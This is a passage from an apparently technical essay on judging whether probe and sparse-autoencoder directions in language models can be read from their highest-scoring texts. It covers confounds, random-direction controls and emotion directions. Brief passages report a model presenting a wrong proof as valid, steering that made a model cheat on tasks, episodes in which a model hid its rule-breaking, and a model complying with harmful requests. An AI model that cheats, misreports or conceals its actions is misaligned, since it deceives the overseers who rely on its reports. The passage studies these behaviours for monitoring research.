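Covariance adjustment can make a confound worse, because it suppresses distractors that vary within the classes, and a perfect confound doesn't vary there. For example, if one coordinate represents the concept, another uncorrelated coordinate represents the answer word, and the class averages differ by 1 on each, then the mean difference is (1, 1). Texts express the concept to varying degrees, so its coordinate might have a within-class variance of 1. The answer word is always the same within a class, so its coordinate might have a variance of only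 0.01. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry by its variance and gives (1, 100), which is almost purely a detector of the answer word. It would still do extremely well on held-out examples written in the same format.

Sadeghi and Becker describe a less obvious case in their own data. They wanted a direction for "unknown", meaning that the model couldn't produce a correct answer, and labelled 4,000 trivia questions by whether any of the model's six attempts was correct. For 68% to 92% of the questions labelled unknown, depending on the model, the model had replied that it didn't know. As they acknowledge, the mean difference therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline to answer from those it will answer correctly. A direction computed from wrong answers alone might have shown how much of the signal was about declining, but they didn't compute one.

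Using a pattern instead of a filter doesn't solve this, since a pattern includes everything that correlates with the label. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern-based vectors and tries to separate the correlated concepts in them.

### Many directions for the same labels

Even with good labels, the data may not determine a single direction. In an experiment on refusal, probes trained with different random seeds had noticeably different directions. The experimenter attributed this to the dataset, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

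The random starting weights may be a simpler part of the explanation. In plain gradient descent, every update to w is a weighted sum of the training activations, and 120 activations span at most 120 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, training would leave the starting weights unchanged in at least 3,976 dimensions unless a penalty shrank them. Those leftover weights affect the scores of new texts but not those of the training examples. Starting from zero weights or adding a penalty avoids this.

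Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides more detailed evidence. It trains a probe to tell true answers from false ones without any labels. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and the probe assigns them probabilities p₁ and p₀ of being true. Training minimises

min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)²

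The first term is small when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero, which rules out assigning 0.5 to everything. The second is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers.

A later re-examination of CCS included untrained probes with random weights as a check. On some easy datasets, these averaged 75% accuracy. The scoring rule explains a little of this. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so the researcher may swap the probe's answers if fewer than half are correct, which means even a random probe never scores below 50%. One of the method's creators replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Both points seem fair, but 50% is the wrong baseline for deciding whether training has found anything special.

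The same experiments repeated CCS twenty times, with each new probe perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, removing the first direction from the activations lowered CCS accuracy from 92% to 91%. But removing the mean difference between true and false answers lowered the accuracy of both CCS and ordinary supervised probes to about 50%.

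The 4,096-coordinate illustration suggests how these two seemingly conflicting results can both hold. If the true mean difference is divided equally among twenty perpendicular directions, each has a cosine of only 0.22 with it. The class averages along each direction are then about 2.2σ apart, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.94. All twenty directions classify well because each contains a small share of the same difference, so removing that difference disables them all, even though the rest of each direction can be almost anything.

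The method's creator also suggested that the twenty probes might sort the answers into true and false in nearly the same way. If so, any of them would serve to get the answers, but their directions could still rank other texts very differently, so we couldn't assume that they stand for the same thing.

Within a single dataset, ten random seeds gave CCS roughly the same direction, at least where the probes were accurate. The choice of token mattered more in GPT-J, an older general language model. Adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer sometimes made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, though accuracy fell less eight layers earlier. The activation at the last token of the last layer is mainly used to predict the next word, so a direction taken from there may depend heavily on how the text ends.

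One name can also cover several directions because people apply it to different behaviours. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, inability to fulfil a request, and needless refusals of harmless questions. The directions were geometrically distinct, so "the refusal direction" depends on which refusals went into the positive class.

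A quick check is to fit the probe twice, on separate halves of the data, and measure the cosine between the resulting directions. A low cosine means that noise or leftover starting weights account for much of the direction. A high cosine is harder to interpret, because if "yes" is the answer in every positive example, both fits will produce nearly the same direction for "yes".

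## How a direction is read from its highest-scoring texts, and how the reading goes wrong

The reading test mostly involves sorting the tokens in a collection of texts (a corpus) by their score, w·h. Some choices in how this is done can make a meaningful direction look like noise or suggest a meaning that isn't there.

### From a corpus to a label

Because an SAE can have millions of features, researchers have largely automated the procedure. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens from the public text dataset RedPajama-v2 through their models and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 windows of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, with the active tokens and their strengths marked, and asked it for a short label.

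They then tested the label on other passages. In their detection test, a language model is given the label and has to identify which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and has to judge whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. A label such as "the word 'return'" might score well on fuzzing but badly on detection if the feature only responds to the word in some contexts.

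The same steps work for a probe direction, with w·h in place of the feature's strength. It also helps to keep only the highest-scoring token from each document, since one repetitive web page could otherwise fill the list.

The label depends on which windows the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that top examples alone often gave concise labels that missed the rest of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly from ten bands of activation strength could give labels too broad to be useful. *DECODE* (2026) took five examples from each of four bands. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter test of the finished label, in which a language model has to rank three new passages with low, medium and high activation. Guessing gets the order right one time in six, and a label that fits only the extreme cases won't help much with the other two passages.

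The reading also depends on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features per layer were never active on the RedPajama sample. Only 1% were inactive on the Pile, which was closer to that SAE's training data. When a feature is never active, the researcher can at least tell that the corpus may not contain its concept. This check isn't available for a probe direction, because some token always has the highest score, even if the concept is missing from the corpus.

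### What a feature's zeros add

Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical feature is active in under 0.01% of contexts. They therefore treat a label as a yes/no classifier that predicts whether the feature is active. For a feature that is almost always off, knowing when it is on covers most of what there is to know.

A probe score is nonzero on practically every token, so the probe has no "off" state. Its trained threshold is not a reliable cutoff for ordinary text, where nearly everything is negative, because researchers usually fit that threshold on data with about as many positive examples as negative ones.

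However, the zeros don't change the top of the list. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, a feature's strength is itself a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Sorting by the weighted sum alone would produce the same top 20 passages. If features have more readable top examples than probes do, the weights must be the reason. The penalty in SAE training favours weights that give a few tokens a large score and leave the rest below zero. Probe training only rewards separating the labelled examples, so the scores of millions of other tokens don't affect it.

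### A good classifier with an unreadable list

A probe can classify well and still have a useless top list just because its concept is rare. For example, a corpus of 100 million tokens might contain only 1,000 about the concept. If the unrelated tokens' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the relevant tokens' scores have the same distribution shifted up by 2.3, the AUROC is about 0.95, which most researchers would be happy with.

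An unrelated token has about a 2 in 10 million chance of scoring above 5.07, and there are 100 million of them, so about 20 do. A relevant token only has to score 2.77 above its own group's average, which has about a 0.28% chance of happening, so about 3 of the 1,000 do. The reader will probably report that these 23 passages have nothing in common, because only three are about the concept.

The direction has actually done a lot of work here. The concept is more than 10,000 times as common in the list as in the corpus, but it started at 1 in 100,000. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, whereas the top list does. Keeping the same corpus and the same cut-off, a fairly small improvement in the probe changes the list completely:

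| Shift of the relevant tokens | AUROC | Unrelated tokens above 5.07 | Relevant tokens above 5.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 20 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 20 | 19 |
| 4.0 | 0.998 | 20 | 142 |

So two probes with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98 look about equally good in a results table, but one may be readable and the other not. The corpus also affects readability. If 100,000 of the tokens were about the concept instead of 1,000, about 280 of them would pass the cut-off even at a shift of 2.3, and the list would be easy to read.

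Using the probe's own threshold would be much worse. That threshold is 1.15, halfway between the two averages, and 875 of the 1,000 relevant tokens score above it, along with about 12.5 million unrelated ones.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, and heavier tails would change all of these numbers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes one source of heavy tails. Many language models produce "massive activations", unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these values were so large that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations.

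The expected variance of a random direction's score divides in the same proportions. In GPT-2, where the share is 97%, a random direction's top list may consist mostly of tokens with massive activations, whatever the text is about. Leaving out the first position is an easy fix in some models. It lowers the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Heavy tails can also make a direction easier to read. If a few clear-cut examples of the concept score far above everything else, the list will be readable even when the AUROC is mediocre, because the top 20 depends only on the extreme scores. A probe's AUROC therefore isn't enough to predict whether people can read its direction.

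### Trained on last tokens, read on every token

Researchers often train a probe on only the last token of each prompt, as the Anthropic team did for its few-shot directions, and then use it to score every token of ordinary web text. This training doesn't ensure sensible scores on other tokens. For instance, if every training activation comes from the end of a prompt, the training data includes no massive activations from the start of a prompt, so the probe can't learn to ignore them.

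In the previous illustration, suppose one token in 1,000 is a semicolon in computer code, and that these semicolons average 3 standard deviations above the mean because of some property that never varied in the training prompts. About 1,900 of the 100,000 semicolons would score above 5.07, and the top list would be all semicolons. A reader would confidently name the direction "semicolons in code". That name fairly describes the top scores on this corpus, but the probe may still do well at the task it was trained for.

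The choice of token within a prompt also matters. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained probes to tell short-term choices from long-term ones. The best probe reached about 93% accuracy on activations from the end of the formatted prompt, which was always the same newline character. Using the last token of the choice itself raised accuracy to 99.2% and lengthened the corresponding steering vector from 2.62 to 30.30. An accuracy of 93% wouldn't make most people suspicious, but the newline carries only what the model's attention has brought there from earlier tokens, so it isn't obvious what a direction found there should respond to in the middle of a news article.

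The relation between activations and the label can also change with the kind of text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) concerns probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did much worse on long answers when the training data came from a different task, although probes trained and tested on the same data still worked well. The activations still contained the information, but reading it required a different direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar problems when probes are used on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

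One remedy is to score only tokens that resemble the training tokens, such as the last token of each passage, in text with the same format as the training prompts. This gives a fairer reading of what the probe has learned, but it leaves out the other tokens. Alternatively, the researcher can train the probe on tokens throughout each passage, so that its scores on them at least result from training.

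### Patterns along random directions

A meaningless direction can also look meaningful, which researchers first noticed in image models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network hadn't trained on and picked out those with the highest value on a single unit (one coordinate of the activation). In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a unit shared some visible property, such as a diagonal stroke. When the researchers ranked the images along a random direction instead, the top images again seemed to share a property. They saw the same in AlexNet, a classifier of ordinary photographs.

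Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning was in the whole space of activations, and that individual units were no more meaningful than random directions. Their evidence is a few rows of pictures, with no count of how many directions looked meaningful and no blind judging. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. That result weakens the conclusion about units, but a random direction can still have a convincing set of top images.

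*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested the same thing more carefully in text. BERT is an older language model that places a special token at the start of its input. The researchers used that token's final-layer activation to represent each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels.

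The top-scoring sentences for neuron 221, one of the activation's 768 coordinates, had different themes in different datasets. In the Quora set, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear label that failed on the next.

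To find out how common this was, six annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Of these sets, 25 contained the top sentences for neurons, 33 contained the top sentences for random directions, and 29 contained randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
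|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-scoring sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. But random directions pass the test 82% of the time and neurons 80%, so passing gives almost no evidence that a particular neuron means anything. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

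The criterion was lenient because a pattern needed only three of the ten sentences, although the average pattern covered about seven. Annotators also varied widely. The strictest found a pattern in 56% of their sets, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per set. Bolukbasi and colleagues count this tendency to see patterns as one cause of the illusion, but annotators found patterns much less often in random sentences, so it can't be the main cause.

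Another cause is the geometry of BERT's activation space, where sentences about similar things lie close together. For any direction, the neighbours of the sentence furthest along it are likely to be far along it too. The top ten sentences then come from the same cluster and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster when the dataset changes.

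The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of questions furthest from the others, and even when they removed the furthest 10%. Outliers had also seemed a likely cause, because the furthest 1% filled 48% of all the top-ten places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's sentences into five bands by score and counted how often words occurred in each band. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they tested, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four datasets, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce. They suspect that such directions are hard to spot from top examples because those sentences also have other things in common.

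Random directions in BERT were very readable, while Anthropic couldn't read any of its few-shot directions, but the two tests were very different. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored one activation per sentence, used fairly narrow datasets and accepted any shared property, including sentence length. The Anthropic team searched broad web text and may have been hoping for a particular concept. A pass or a failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the same readers have judged random directions under the same conditions.

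A related check is to randomise the model instead of the direction. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, especially in larger models, labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. The random models' features tended to be simpler, often responding to just one word or a few. Someone who reads "the word 'river'" from a list of top examples may be right, but could have found the same thing in an untrained network.

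### Below the top of the list

Even a correct reading of the top examples can describe the direction poorly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the objection has practical consequences. If we shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature was active, weaker activations on text without errors would cause constant false alarms. Raising the threshold would prevent them but miss some real errors.

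Other features also change meaning between high and low scores. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose top examples are about nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones are about international conflict in general. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a green court with white lines is enough for a low score on one image feature, but the high-scoring images contain a tennis ball, so someone labeling the feature from those images would mention only the ball.

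A commenter on the Anthropic critique replied that one should weight each activation by its strength instead of just counting activations. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, with strength 10 on five tokens about the bridge and strength 0.5 on 95 tokens about other things. The bridge accounts for 5% of the feature's activity by count but 51% by weight. Weighting seems a sensible way to judge a feature, but it doesn't carry over to probes very well, because a probe score has no natural zero and adding a constant to every score would change the weights.

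*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much the strongest activations matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording the effect on accuracy and loss for each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activation accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. Stronger activations do more, and these images had over seven times the effect of an average image, but there are very few of them. The top 10% of images accounted for 31% of the effect, and the top half for 77%.

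SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so their effects are probably more concentrated than this. A probe score, like these neurons, is active on nearly every input. But unlike a neuron, a probe direction is fitted afterwards by a researcher, and the model may not use it in its computation.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of giving it a single name:

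predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the concept is present in the image, taken from human labels or from a second model that matches images to text. The method first fits weights for a large set of concepts, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. It then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time, up to ten, as long as each noticeably improves the prediction. Finally, it predicts the neuron's activation on new images and compares the predictions with the real values. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals, which its top images would not have shown.

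This kind of description suits a probe direction well. The few-shot direction from a gushing and a lukewarm compliment could be described as "flattery plus exclamation marks", which would be accurate and would show that the direction had picked up exclamation marks as well as flattery. But the top-scoring texts might not reveal a mixture like this. In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a direction combines ten concepts and each sentence is about only one of them. The top ten sentences could then include one about each concept, and a reader would see no pattern. A few-shot direction is also a mixture, so this could well be why the Anthropic team couldn't read its own.

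Researchers have to supply the list of candidate concepts, so an unexpected confound shows up only if it is on the list. Oikarinen and Weng also tested the method on images, where a ready-made model can estimate the probability that a picture contains a ski, but it is harder to estimate whether a token in a long text is "about" secrecy.

Another option is to keep the passages and group them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples passages from several high percentiles of the scores, clusters them by meaning and labels each cluster separately. This needs no list of concepts, and it would have separated the ten topics in the example above, provided the sample contained several passages on each.

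### Controls for a fair test

These problems suggest some controls for a test of whether people can read a probe direction:

1. Mix the real direction with decoys, and prepare all the lists in the same way. Vectors of random numbers are rather weak decoys, because the errors in a few-shot direction tend to lie where texts vary most. It would be better to shuffle the labels and fit the direction again, or to subtract the activations of two randomly chosen texts. If the label for the real direction predicts new scores better than the labels for all of 19 decoys, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that this was luck.

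2. Write the label from one corpus and test it on another. The second corpus must contain the concept, or a good label will fail for no interesting reason. It should also have the same format and token positions, unless the aim is to find out whether the reading survives a change in them.

3. Keep the reader blind to the training labels and to which lists are decoys. A different person, or a language model that sees only the finished label, should then predict which new passages score high. Given how much the annotators differed in the BERT study, at least two people should read each list.

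4. Sample lower score bands too. For a probe, one has to define these by rank, for example by taking passages from the top 0.001%, the top 0.1% and the middle of the distribution. The label should become less accurate gradually as the score falls. If it fits only the top 20 passages, it describes those passages and not the direction.

It also helps to repeat the random draw. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for about 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Individual features' scores changed even though the averages hardly did. In one test, a language model had to predict activations from the label alone, and the ten best features on the Pile overlapped less than chance with the ten best on C4, another collection of general web text. Differences in subject matter can't easily explain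 this. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, so a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear only about three times. A single score for one direction from one sample is weak evidence, though larger samples might give steadier results.

Lower bands can show that a label is wrong, but they don't solve the rarity problem. In the earlier illustration, about 45 relevant tokens score above 4, along with almost 3,200 unrelated ones, so the concept is even harder to spot there than at the very top. A researcher who suspects rarity is the cause can plant a known number of passages about the concept in the corpus, without telling the reader, and check where they rank. If the planted passages score well above average but few reach the top 20, the direction responds to the concept and the list was too short to show it. If they reach the top and the reader still can't name the concept,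 the problem is with the reading.

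## What the highest-scoring texts have shown for particular directions

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each word on a list that includes "afraid", "proud" and "desperate". Like Anthropic's few-shot directions of 2024, they are differences between average activations, but each comes from more than a thousand texts instead of one or two. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that was not trained as an assistant, then classified the tokens that scored highest. Many of the top passages were emotional, but one was a patent for an engine.

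### Making 171 emotion directions

By Hollowell's account of the original method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, with 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers fed them back to the model, recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is

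w = average over its 1,200 stories − average over all the stories

This subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style. It also removes most of the effect of topic, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics.

Scores on these raw directions could still depend on things unrelated to emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned them. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main axes along which those activations varied, taking enough axes to cover half of the variance. They then removed every one of these axes from every emotion direction. For an axis u of length 1, the step is

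w becomes w − (w·u)u

after which w is perpendicular to u. If u tracks how formal a conversation is, for example, moving along it no longer changes the emotion score. The step can't remove a confound that hardly varies in neutral dialogues, and how much danger a character is in is presumably one of those.

The 171 cleaned directions were arranged sensibly, with a main axis of variation that ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of the words. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds, in its summary of the work, that the directions generalised across varied contexts, and that those for the current speaker's emotion overlapped with those from third-person stories. But a sensible arrangement doesn't guarantee readable top examples, because it depends on how the directions relate to each other, not on which texts score highest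 on any one of them.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed high-scoring passages from four public text collections, in which the strongly scoring stretches were emotionally relevant. They also trained a separate probe, by logistic regression, to detect a character's lasting emotional state. Its top passages had little discernible emotional content, and its scores on ordinary documents were very low. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the probe had learned quirks of its training texts. That's plausible, but the successful directions, which were computed by subtraction, also had a different target from this probe. The comparison therefore doesn't show that subtraction gives more readable directions than logistic regression.

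### What scored highest in Gemma

Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design and checked 300 of them by hand. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none named it. Hollowell then scored about 25 million tokens from 47,274 documents, a mix of general text and chatbot conversations from the four sources Anthropic had used.

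Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The high-scoring tokens were contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't", or parts of citations and figure references. The patent, for a combustion engine, was among the top passages for both emotions. A shortage of examples is very unlikely to be the reason here, since 1,000 examples per class were enough for a cosine of 0.96 with the true difference in the earlier illustration of sampling noise. A leftover confound is more likely, because stories about desperate people may well contain "couldn't" unusually often. That would explain the contractions but not the figure references.

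Hollowell next took the single highest-scoring token for each of the 171 emotions. For 52.6% of them, it was a token that couldn't express an emotion by itself:

| Type of token | Share of emotions |
|---|---|
| Number | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 6.4% |

One of the chatbot datasets replaces people's names with codes, and for 36 emotions the top token was the digit in such a code, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Nearly all of these were social emotions such as embarrassment, gratitude and outrage, which tend to come up where a text mentions other people. The result may be an accident of the dataset. The model might also be storing emotional information at the names, since Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that language models partly gather the sentiment of a text at names and punctuation. Hollowell suggests removing the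 emotion directions at such positions only, to see whether later layers lose the information, but hasn't run the experiment.

As a control, Hollowell classified 200 random directions the same way. They peaked on numbers, punctuation, whitespace or function words 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions. With one peak per direction, that gap would be almost three standard errors if all the peaks were independent, but related emotions often share a peak. If the 171 emotion directions count as only 60 independent ones, the gap shrinks to about two standard errors. The emotion directions probably do peak on these tokens less often than random ones, but the shared peaks weaken the evidence. The control also covers only the type of token. Hollowell doesn't report anyone checking whether the random directions' passages also seemed to have a theme.

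Another check was whether the emotion's own name was the highest-scoring token in its top documents. Of the 3,420 top documents (20 for each emotion), only 148 contained the name, and it scored highest in 9 of those (6.1%). The top documents averaged about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would match a word that occurs once less than 0.1% of the time. The training stories also avoided the name, so there was no particular reason for it to score highest. Hollowell nevertheless treats the 6.1% as a poor result.

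Hollowell concludes that the directions find emotional passages, but that the highest-scoring token is often not where the emotion is. Counts support the second claim. The first rests mainly on the judgement of one person who knew the labels, with no tally of how many passages were apt, and "desperate" and "surprised" are clear exceptions to it.

The scoring method may be part of the problem. Sofroniew and colleagues fitted the directions to averages over long stretches of story, but the top list depends on single tokens, so one odd digit can outrank a page of emotional text. Ranking passages by their average score would be closer to how the directions were made. It would also be an easy way to check whether the engine patent is in the list because of the direction or because of a few unusual tokens.

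### Sixteen fears and one list

The top passages also fail to separate related emotions. Hollowell listed the top 20 passages for each of sixteen fear directions, and the 320 entries contained only 72 different peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did "on edge" and "unnerved". Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector for racing hearts. Eight of ten joy directions had the same top token, a digit from an anonymised name in one chatbot conversation.

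Some of this is unavoidable. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so they give nearly the same score to any text, and people would also struggle to tell the two words apart. Labeling all sixteen lists "fear" would be reasonable, but "scared" and "unnerved" would be too specific, because nothing in the top passages supports the distinction.

For the same reason, Hollowell's most impressive result is weaker evidence than it seems. Across all pairs of emotions, the similarity of two directions correlated at 0.907 with how closely their token scores rose and fell together. But two nearly parallel directions must have nearly identical scores whatever they represent, so meaningless directions could show much the same pattern.

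Hollowell also rebuilt the directions from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before any layer has run. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96 there, which suggests that much of the structure reflects which words occur in the stories rather than any processing by the model of how a character feels. However, the pleasant–unpleasant axis's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 in the embeddings to 0.72 at the layer Hollowell studied.

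### Emotions or situations

Suppose a passage about someone trapped in a burning house scores high on the "desperate" direction. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the direction may track a situation with high stakes and dwindling options rather than the feeling of desperation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction made from emotion stories would pick up either.

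Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that setting details in their stories may partly confound the directions. Peiris thinks changing the stories wouldn't solve the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion labels will also recover whatever accompanies those emotions. The shared topics don't prevent this. Two stories can both be about a job interview, but the desperate one probably needs a character who is running out of money.

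Peiris's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" score rose during the honest attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented the resulting proof, which was wrong. Peiris finds satisfaction strange here because the model had achieved nothing, and thinks "has found a way forward" describes the situation well. This isn't a strong argument, because a person who believed the trick had worked would feel satisfied too.

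Peiris also points out that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat on tasks more often, but in text that showed no desperation. People, too, can be desperate without sounding it. Still, Peiris is right that almost everything Sofroniew and colleagues report would be expected on either reading.

Peiris proposes deciding between them by applying the emotion directions to episodes in which the model hid its rule-breaking. Anthropic had examined these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, including some for concealment, but hadn't reported emotion scores. If the emotion scores stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a safety team that monitored only emotions would miss something important. But that result wouldn't settle what "desperate" represents, because scores on a genuine emotion direction could also stay flat if the model was calm while hiding its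 rule-breaking.

A more direct test would be to score passages in which fear and danger occur separately, such as ones about a surgeon who stays calm in an emergency or a student who panics over an easy quiz. These passages are less common in ordinary text, so few are likely to appear among the highest-scoring examples. The racing hearts in Gemma's fear passages are slight evidence for emotion, since they describe how fear feels rather than what is dangerous, but racing hearts are also common in frightening scenes.

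### Sorting within a narrow collection

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained concept activation vectors in image classifiers to separate images of a concept from random images. In some cases, 30 images of a concept were enough. They then sorted images they hadn't used in training by the cosine similarity between each image's activation and the vector. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation, so an image can't rank at the top just because its activation is large.

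Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, and the top three were pinstripes. They also sorted neckties by a "model women" vector, and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They present both results as evidence that the vectors match their concepts. The necktie result is fairly convincing, but the pinstripe result is less so, because someone who hadn't heard of the CEO label would surely have called the direction "pinstripes" or "suits". This suggests that the vector represents what the executives in the training photographs were wearing. Kim and colleagues also recommend sorting images to find biases like this, and the CEO list works well for that purpose.

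The test was also easy because each list came from a single class of images, so sorting only had to pick up differences among stripes or among neckties, and the readers knew which concept to expect. An appendix shows corgi images sorted by "porous", where it isn't clear what the correct order would be.

Kim and colleagues used a serious control to test whether a vector consistently affects the network's class scores. They typically retrained each vector 500 times against different random images. Each time, they measured how often a small step along the vector raised the network's score for some class, such as zebra. If the results weren't consistently above or below 50%, they discarded the vector. This removed a "dotted" vector that had seemed to matter for zebras. But a vector named "CEO" could pass this check whether it tracks CEOs or suits, so the check doesn't test whether the name is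 right.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published top examples for another kind of classifier, the attention probe. A plain linear probe has one direction and needs a single activation per text, usually the last token's or the average. An attention probe with one head, the kind EleutherAI displayed, also learns how much each token should count:

score = sum over all tokens t of α_t × (v·h_t)

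Here v corresponds to the ordinary probe direction, and the weights α_t come from a second direction, q. The probe computes q·h_t for each token, adds a term for the token's position, and rescales the results to be positive and sum to 1. A reader therefore has to work out both which tokens get large weights and what the probe measures at those tokens.

EleutherAI trained these probes on two small Gemma models and displayed the top examples for each dataset. It calls the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating" and gives one example, a probe that attended to gender-related words in a set of short biographies. The examples revealed a confound if the label was the person's occupation, but if the label was gender, the probe should use those words. In either case, the examples show what the probe attends to (q) more than what v represents. EleutherAI reports no comparison with random or untrained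 probes.

### Ranking training data

If a direction represents a bad trait, safety researchers might be able to find the training examples that teach the trait by reading those that score highest on it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with "persona vectors", directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the training data's scores on these vectors correlated strongly with how the model's behaviour changed after training. This supports using the vectors to predict such changes, but a person might still be unable to name the trait from the top texts.

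Xiao and Aranguri took a similar approach with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also released its training data. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They found 150 prompts that triggered this behavior and averaged the difference between the activations of a harmful response and a harmless one to get a direction. They then ranked 378,341 training items, each a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, by comparing this direction with the difference between the two responses.

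The top items were consistently harmful requests for which the training data preferred the response that complied. To test whether these items mattered, Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 of them and retrained the model. Its rate of harmful responses to such prompts fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, whereas removing 30,000 random items lowered it only to 6.7%.

The retraining tests the ranking more than the description, but the study also has some evidence on the description. A language model ranked the same items by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one, which is close to the pattern people had seen. Removing the top 30,000 items in the model's ranking lowered the rate to 3.6%. When only 3,000 items were removed, the model's ranking did better than the direction's (3.5% against 5.1%). Since the description worked about as well as the direction, it must have captured a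 good part of what the direction was finding.

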